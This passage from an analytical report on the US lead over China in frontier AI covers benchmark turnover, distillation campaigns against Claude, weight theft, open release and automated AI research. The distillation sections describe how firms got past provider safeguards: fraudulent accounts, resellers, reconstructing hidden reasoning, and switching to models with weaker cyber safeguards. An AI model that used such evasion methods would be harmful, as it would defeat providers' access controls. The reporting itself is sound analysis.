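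The lead is plausibly widening, because there is evidence that its next drop will come late. The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.5 and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Smaller releases could fill part of the interval. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If the next Chinese flagships arrive in the first half of 2027 and are still nine months or more behind, the lead will have grown more than ordinary release timing can explain. The figures to the end of November do not yet establish such growth.

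This is a weak test of the three views of a first-mover lead. The lag has been roughly stable while American companies used AI for more and more of their research, but that is only weak evidence against a lead that grows late and suddenly. If the late 2026 delays last, they would favor the view that chips and protection against copying determine how long a lead is.

### Turnover at the top

The leading company's position has been far less secure than the leading country's. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, according to a count by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

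Many of these changes were tiny. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores put GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9 on February 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 two weeks later, and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7 two weeks after that. Each score could be off by several points, so the order might have been different with other tests. The median also counts time in the lead per model, not per company. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4 Pro with the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro in April, one model's time in the lead ended, but OpenAI did not lose the lead to a rival.

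The ranking can also miss the real leader. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, but too few test results were public to calculate an ECI score. An estimated score of 161, by scaling01, would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The turnover shows that several companies can reach nearly the same level within weeks, but a company that withholds its best model might be further ahead than its place in the ranking.

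The lead stayed in the United States throughout this turnover. Every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and scaling01 still put American models ahead in July 2026.

A country can keep its lead even when a rival overtakes one of its companies. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Google's models had already fallen behind the best Chinese models, but the United States remained ahead because of OpenAI and Anthropic.

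Anthropic may be improving faster than other AI companies, American or Chinese. By scaling01's estimates, it gained about 18 ECI points a year without counting Mythos Preview and 25 with it, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. At 18 points a year against 14, Anthropic would gain about three months of progress on OpenAI every year. But each rate is based on only a handful of releases, so a single strong or weak model can change it a lot, as Mythos Preview did to Anthropic's.

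### How past predictions have fared

In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the leading companies would get too far ahead for others to catch. The prediction was about a group of companies, so changes in which American companies lead do not count against it. The test is whether a company outside the group reaches the frontier after 2026. No Chinese company had done so by late November, but Moonshot came close enough in July that the prediction has little support so far.

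In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher took nearly the opposite position, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning lasting protection from competitors, and that open-source developers were catching up fast. Closed models nevertheless stayed ahead on the ECI throughout the next three years, though open-weight models came within a few months of them. The memo was right that the closed models could not pull far ahead, but wrong if it meant that they would soon lose their lead.

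80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Epoch AI's seven-month average for 2023 to 2025 falls within that range, as do most of the late 2026 estimates. 80,000 Hours also quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that China was "just nanoseconds behind". No measurement in the table supports Huang's claim, not even the index most favorable to Chinese models.

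Forecasts that China or open models would draw level have failed so far. Heim expected Chinese models to match the best American ones in 2025, and they did not. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated a trend in June and found that the lag between open and closed models would reach zero around 3 December. The post was half joking and warned that the trend came from a single benchmark. A week before that date, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap also makes scaling01's projection that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the index in February 2027 look unlikely, although he distrusted the index.

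His ECI forecasts can't be judged yet. He projected that the national trend would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. He also projected the two fastest Chinese companies separately, with Moonshot reaching that level around December 23, 2026 and Z.ai around December 31, and 90% ranges that run into February and April. The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 make the December dates hard to meet unless one of the smaller interim models is already good enough.

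## Distillation: how rivals train on a leader's answers

Reuters' sources said that American defenses against distillation had already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. If the sources are right, a useful part of both companies' progress had come from training on American models' answers, and the length of the American lead depends partly on who can collect those answers.

### Learning from worked answers

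In distillation, a developer first sends a model many prompts and saves the answers as training data, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate. The model that answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from the answers is called the student. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or any knowledge of how the teacher's owner trained it.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a national security think tank in Washington, explains where the answers fit into training. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. They then refine it, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems whose answers can be checked and gets a reward for those it solves.

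Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because a model has to find a correct solution before it can learn from one. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get its first success, and the reward shows only that the whole attempt worked, not which steps made it work. A teacher model that solves the same problem half the time needs about two attempts, and the student model can then learn from every step of the solution. The teacher's attempts also run on its owner's chips, which greatly helps a rival that has few chips.

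Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions also makes later reinforcement learning more efficient, because the student starts with more successes to learn from. Developers also use a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade their own model's attempts. Only a very capable model can judge whether a student has correctly completed a complex task, such as rewriting a large piece of software.

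The most valuable answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviews Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and describes this reasoning as the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American companies lead most clearly.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on two tests of competition mathematics, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%. The sizes count only active parameters, the ones a model uses at any one moment.

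| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second largest | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third largest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on the other two tests. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and to reach a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more.

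Epoch AI trusts the smaller figure more, because a student can do well on a few tests without acquiring the teacher's general ability. It also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on its effect there. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

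### Ordinary practice and fraud

American companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for doing the same. LawAI quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

The dispute over distillation is about permission. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization, usually through fraud, such as opening accounts with stolen credit cards. CNAS uses a narrower term, "adversarial distillation", which covers only copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary, so an American company could do the same thing without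 meeting that definition.

Chinese critics see a double standard. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies treat a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security when China uses it. Fortune (2026) noted that people disagree about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. But the technique's wide acceptance doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts.

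A student model learns as much from answers taken without permission as from answers that were paid for, so permission affects the length of a lead only through what the leader can block. Even a perfect block would leave an indirect route, because once one Chinese company has distilled an American model's abilities into an open-weight model and released it, its competitors can distill from that model.

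### The campaigns of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

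In June, Anthropic told American senators about a larger campaign. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, the company attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. By September, it had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million, for a period that overlaps with the first. Anthropic's September report gives these figures:

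| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so their sum would not be meaningful. DeepSeek, for example, averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and accuses MiniMax of secretly running a service that resells access to American models.

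All these counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check them because only the provider sees the traffic. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified them from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behavior.

Other accusers make the same general charge, though they don't confirm the numbers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Google documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name a culprit. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) ("Anthropic accuses Chinese models of using Claude without authorization") reports that on September 8 the FBI and two other American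 agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability a rival gained. Z.ai used most of its three million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi, saving at least some of them for training. Anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service during those days might have been scoring Claude instead, although testers could also run Kimi elsewhere because its weights are open.

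The amount of text is more informative. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Even a third of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is roughly one order of magnitude rather than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims.

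The three companies' shares were also unequal. If all exchanges were about equally long, DeepSeek's 1% contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's share was at least nineteen times as large as that data. The exchanges reported in February could therefore account for a good deal of MiniMax's progress but not much of DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek collected far more than Anthropic detected.

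### What copying is worth in months

The figures that 80,000 Hours reported come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months and that distillation lets rivals recover about 6.5 of those months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based the first number on how capability has risen with compute in the past, and the second on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

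The 13 months depend on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of f every year, and the follower's own compute stays the same, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute will need

12 × ln(16)/ln(f)

months to reach the leader's present level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this factor by comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Its results differ with the way it averages them.

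| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months that a 16-fold advantage is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's guess of January 2025 | 4-fold | 24 |
| Implied by IFP's 13 months | 13-fold | 13 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 12 |
| MIRI, expected for the coming year | 20-fold | 11 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 8 |

So 13 months is a reasonable figure within a wide range. The lead in every row would be shorter if the follower's compute were growing. But the newer models in MIRI's data may take less compute to train partly because their developers distilled older ones. If so, the last three rows already include some of the benefit of copying, and the lead from compute alone would be longer.

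The estimate of 6.5 months is less certain. It depends on distillation being equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. If it were equivalent to only a twofold increase, it would recover about 3 months, and if it were equivalent to an eightfold increase, almost 10. The R1 experiments do little to narrow this range, since they suggest a gain of several-fold on one test and more than a hundredfold on another.

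IFP's result matches the record. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. But a lag of that length would also be expected without distillation if the best Chinese companies had reduced their effective disadvantage from 16-fold to fourfold by concentrating their chips on a few models.

CNAS runs into the same difficulty with individual skills. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI test. Distillation could explain this, because science and programming may be easier to copy. But Chinese developers may also have chosen to put scarce resources into skills that customers pay for. Telling these explanations apart would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds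 of millions of dollars.

ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader saves companies more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of what they gain. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. American companies pay a premium for new training data and for practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Suppliers often sell the same material to others months later at a much lower price. Followers also learn from published results which methods are worth trying. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

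### What the defenses have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning and use programs called classifiers to look for signs of copying in the requests they receive. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so that it can ban them all at once. It can also require users to prove their identity.

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. Both figures come from the companies that built the defenses.

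Even a 99% cut might leave enough data to be useful. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, which would contain 14 to 38 billion tokens at the length Lambert's estimate implies. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But quality matters as well as amount, and a student model learns less from answers without their reasoning.

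Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards". The Chinese companies have already done so several times. They buy access through a large gray market of resellers, and when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improve greatly.

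ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skill least. A model that works on a customer's software has to edit files and run tests on the customer's computer, so the customer sees every action it takes. A Chinese company can train its own model on those actions and the resulting code, check the code by running it, and continue with reinforcement learning. Programming is also where China seems to have copied the most and come closest to the United States.

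Distillation is also hard for a leading country to prevent because several of its companies have good models. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Z.ai's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's defenses can protect abilities that only its own models have, but they do little to protect the national lead if a domestic competitor offers nearly the same abilities with weaker safeguards.

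### A copy trails its original

Like the follower in Gan's model, a student that only imitates its teacher cannot overtake it. Epoch AI therefore thinks a company can pass the leader only through its own innovations, and expects companies with more compute to find more of them. It also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of abilities.

Copying also takes time. Even if a follower could reproduce a new model's methods on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. A follower also needs access to a model to distill it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. That may be one reason why no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview more than seven months after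 its release, although the size of the jump in capability could also explain the delay.

But a company can catch up by distillation and then try to get ahead through its own reinforcement learning, starting from a much better model than it could have built alone. For Chinese companies, the obstacle at that stage is a shortage of compute. If they had enough, distillation would have helped them overtake the leader, even though it could not put them ahead by itself.

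### If the leader slows down

In Gan's model, a follower slows down once its leader stops. In December 2026, ChinaTalk considered two ways American companies might slow down and reached a similar conclusion about China. It disagreed with the common view that China would keep the same pace and eventually take the lead.

One option is to limit the compute they put into AI development or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

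IFP's figures support that conclusion on only one of two readings. If American companies gave up three-quarters of their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to fourfold, and compute alone would then give them a lead of 6.5 months. They would keep a little over three months of that lead if distillation always recovers half of it, but nothing if distillation always recovers 6.5 months. Both readings fit today's figures equally well. The first is more plausible if followers learn less as the gap closes, as they do in Gan's equation.

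The other way is for companies to keep building at full speed but wait longer to release finished models, for instance to test them. Suppose that following the leader saves Chinese companies six months and that American companies delay every release by six months. The Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, such a delay would probably preserve the true American lead and might even lengthen it. The lead would look smaller to the public, because the best American models would be unreleased.

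ChinaTalk argues that this strengthens the case for the United States to regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. But it infers how much China needs American models from a period when copying them was cheap. Interconnected argues that Chinese companies distill mainly to quickly make up for a lack of training data. They could instead pay experts to write solutions, or build their own practice environments, and a long American slowdown would give them the time and a reason to do so.

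Their progress in programming makes this more likely. A model that can write and test code can produce some of its own training problems and do part of the work of AI research. ChinaTalk acknowledges that China's dependence on American models changes over time. If that dependence falls as Chinese models improve, a pause of a few months might do the United States little harm, but a pause of several years would be safe only if Chinese companies were still short of chips.

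## Theft, leaks, open release and independent rediscovery

Even if American companies could stop all distillation, rivals could still steal a model or the methods behind it, download one that its developer has released, hire people who know how it works, or rediscover the methods themselves. These routes differ in what they give a follower and how much time they save.

### What a thief gets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished model, but the weights don't show how the owner trained it, so the thief still has to work out how to build the next one. Stolen training methods can be reused for later models, but the thief has no model to use until a training run finishes, which takes perhaps three months.

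In Gan's equation, a theft of weights cuts the gap to zero at once. It doesn't change the speed of the follower's own research or the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, so the gap opens again. With the numbers used earlier, where the lead settles at six months, the gap would grow back to three months after about five months and to almost five after a year. A follower would have to steal each new model to stay level. If the stolen model could do useful AI research, it would also speed up the follower's research. An increase from 0.2 to 0.5 units a month would make the lead settle at just under four months instead of six.

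Stealing a rival's methods mainly reduces the number of experiments a company has to run. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final training runs. A company that knew in advance which experiments would succeed could skip many of them, but it would still need chips for the final run. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

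Methods are harder to guard than weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Its owner can keep the file on a few secure servers and limit how much data leaves them. Methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, as a later RAND report on protecting them points out, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND still thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially with practical measures.

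### Leaks and thefts on record

In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with researchers, leaked online. Abiri notes that developers soon built a family of models on it. The leak mostly helped people who had no large model of their own. It didn't bring China to the frontier, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

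In another case Abiri cites, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal AI development in 2023. He also mentions more than 225,000 stolen ChatGPT logins, but a customer's login gives access only to a model's answers, not to its weights or the methods used to build it.

The courts have examined one theft of methods in detail. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's platform and adds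 that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Ding received a sentence one day short of twelve months.

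The Justice Department and Ding are both appealing. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department wants the espionage convictions reinstated. Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

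Ding was convicted of stealing trade secrets, but the convictions don't show that a leading Chinese developer used them to build better models. The chip blueprints would be of little use to a company that couldn't get the chips made. The software for coordinating thousands of chips is probably more useful, because much of its design applies to other chips too.

These thefts and leaks all date from 2022 and 2023, and none gave a rival the weights of the best model at the time. This is only weak evidence that later models are safe from theft, because the OpenAI breach did not become public until July 2024, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret.

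### What present security could stop

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scale that most people now use to discuss the security of model weights. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-authored the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It then defines five security levels.

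*Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, explains that a company at security level 1 can defend itself only against amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop more advanced cybercriminals or insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target. Companies don't publish their levels, so the speaker could only guess that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

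Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put AI companies at levels 2 to 3. They conclude that current security cannot prevent theft by states and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get a company to level 4 or 5. If these estimates are right, a company can keep out amateurs and many criminals, may fail to stop a dishonest employee, and would probably lose its weights to a major state determined to steal them.

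In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for level 5. It aims for security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Most companies would have to move up two or three levels to meet it.

AI might help companies secure their systems, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it could also supply some of the expertise a thief needs to steal a model and run it.

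### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals no longer need to steal them. Most open-weight models near the frontier come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so their release helps Chinese companies learn from one another rather than transferring American knowledge to China. It also lets any other country with enough chips start only a few months behind the United States.

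American companies can learn from these models too. Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of compute copy from companies with little, especially when the models are open. Open release therefore makes it hard for the United States to be far ahead of everyone, but it does much less to shrink the American lead over China.

Companies also change their minds about open release. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favor of open models, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving further toward closed models. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that Chinese companies tend to release their weights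 "for now, at least".

If most Chinese companies stopped releasing their models openly, third countries would suffer most, because they would lose their cheapest way to stay close to the frontier. Chinese companies could no longer study one another's models, and American companies would have less to learn from China. The gap between the two countries could therefore widen or narrow, and outsiders would find it harder to measure.

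### Knowing that it can be done

A follower can also rebuild a breakthrough from the little that the leader has made public. In late 2020, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew some high-level facts about the design, for example that a single network went from related protein sequences to a finished structure, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on the day RoseTTAFold appeared.

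RoseTTAFold, the copy, was less accurate than the original, AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. RoseTTAFold therefore fell about twice as far short of a perfect score, though it probably used only half as much compute.

The second case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it in September 2024, and several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released its model, R1, four months after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

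DeepSeek's lag was probably longer than four months, because OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. R1 may also not be a pure case of rediscovery, since OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of collecting answers from OpenAI's models.

Knowing that something works shortens the search for how to do it. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches and only one of them works. A company that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. A rival that has heard enough to narrow the list to three needs an average of two. The first company also can't be sure that any of the ten will work, so it may put only a small team on the problem. Once it succeeds, its rivals can justify large teams and try all three approaches at once. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time that many people thought impossible until someone achieved it.

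AlphaFold 2 and o1 are well known partly because others caught up with them quickly, so they may make rediscovery look easier than it usually is. Claude Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 that a model that capable was possible, yet no Chinese company had matched it by late November. Knowing that something can be done helps a follower most when it lacks an idea, and much less when it lacks the chips to carry the idea out.

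Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up a tenfold shortage of compute this way. It cites a study of other industries, which found that a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when firms with similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor measure of AI capability, but an effect of that size gives no reason to expect followers to close the whole gap.

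### Researchers who change employers

Researchers who change jobs take their know-how with them, including what they learned from failed approaches, which companies rarely publish. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Someone who leaves without any documents can still save a new employer months of failed experiments, though nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves.

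The movement of researchers does not clearly favor followers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but many others move from universities and smaller laboratories to the richest companies. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

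Know-how also spreads more easily between companies that are close together. Many of the leading American companies are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people change employers without moving house and talk to friends at rival firms. This may partly explain why American companies have overtaken one another so often while no Chinese company has taken the lead.

### Does secrecy slow rivals or hide the lead?

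Leading companies appear to share less than they used to. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's methods in a scientific paper, but OpenAI did not do the same for o1. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. These restrictions make copying harder, though a few examples can't show how much secrecy has grown.

As ChinaTalk argued about delayed releases, holding back a finished model hides part of the lead and also protects it, because rivals can't train on the model's answers. They may not know that such a model is possible. Once the company announces the model, rivals learn that it is possible, even if the company releases nothing. Rivals learned from Anthropic's announcement what Mythos Preview could do, but they could not collect its answers.

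Keeping secrets from customers does little to stop a spy or a departing employee from taking those secrets. To prevent that, a company would have to restrict what its own researchers know, which would slow its research because they learn from one another.

If secrecy were already slowing diffusion much, Chinese models should be falling further behind the models that American companies release. The estimates up to late November don't establish that they are. But the full effect of secrecy would take time to appear, since in Gan's model a lead widens only gradually after diffusion slows.

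## Whether automated AI research would widen the lead

How fast a follower can copy matters less if the leader's progress speeds up enough. The dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe depends on such a speedup once AI does most or all AI research.

### How fast research gets harder

The argument is mainly about software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code that go into an AI system. A developer can use better software almost at once, while better chips need factories that take years to build. Researchers often measure software quality by the compute it saves, so software that reaches the same capability with half as much compute counts as twice as good.

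Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A number called r measures this effect as how many times software quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes software 2.8 times as good if r is 1.5, but only 1.6 times as good if r is 0.7.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Once the software is twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

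2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.79 if r is 1.5, so progress accelerates, and 1.35 if r is 0.7, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
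| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 1.6 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. If r is 1.5, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into 29 months. A disagreement of less than one about the value of r can therefore lead to very different forecasts.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the evidence favors acceleration. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree with reservations. They cite an analysis by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and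 nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That is quicker than the table suggests. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, progress would take 26 months to become ten times faster. The result depends on how fast software is improving at the start, which nobody outside the companies knows well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from threefold to tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 7.6 to 3.6 months.

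The estimates of r come from limited data on human research. Automated researchers might run into diminishing returns sooner, for instance because a million copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. The literature is also less independent than one would expect from the number of papers, because some people worked on several of them. Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the main study of compute bottlenecks and Cunningham's paper, and Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors.

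### Do experiments need more chips?

The calculation above assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionally more research, even if the number of chips stays the same. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

If thinking can substitute for experiments, a company with a million AI researchers can analyze each result more carefully and run only the most promising tests. Otherwise, the extra researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would test no more ideas than before.

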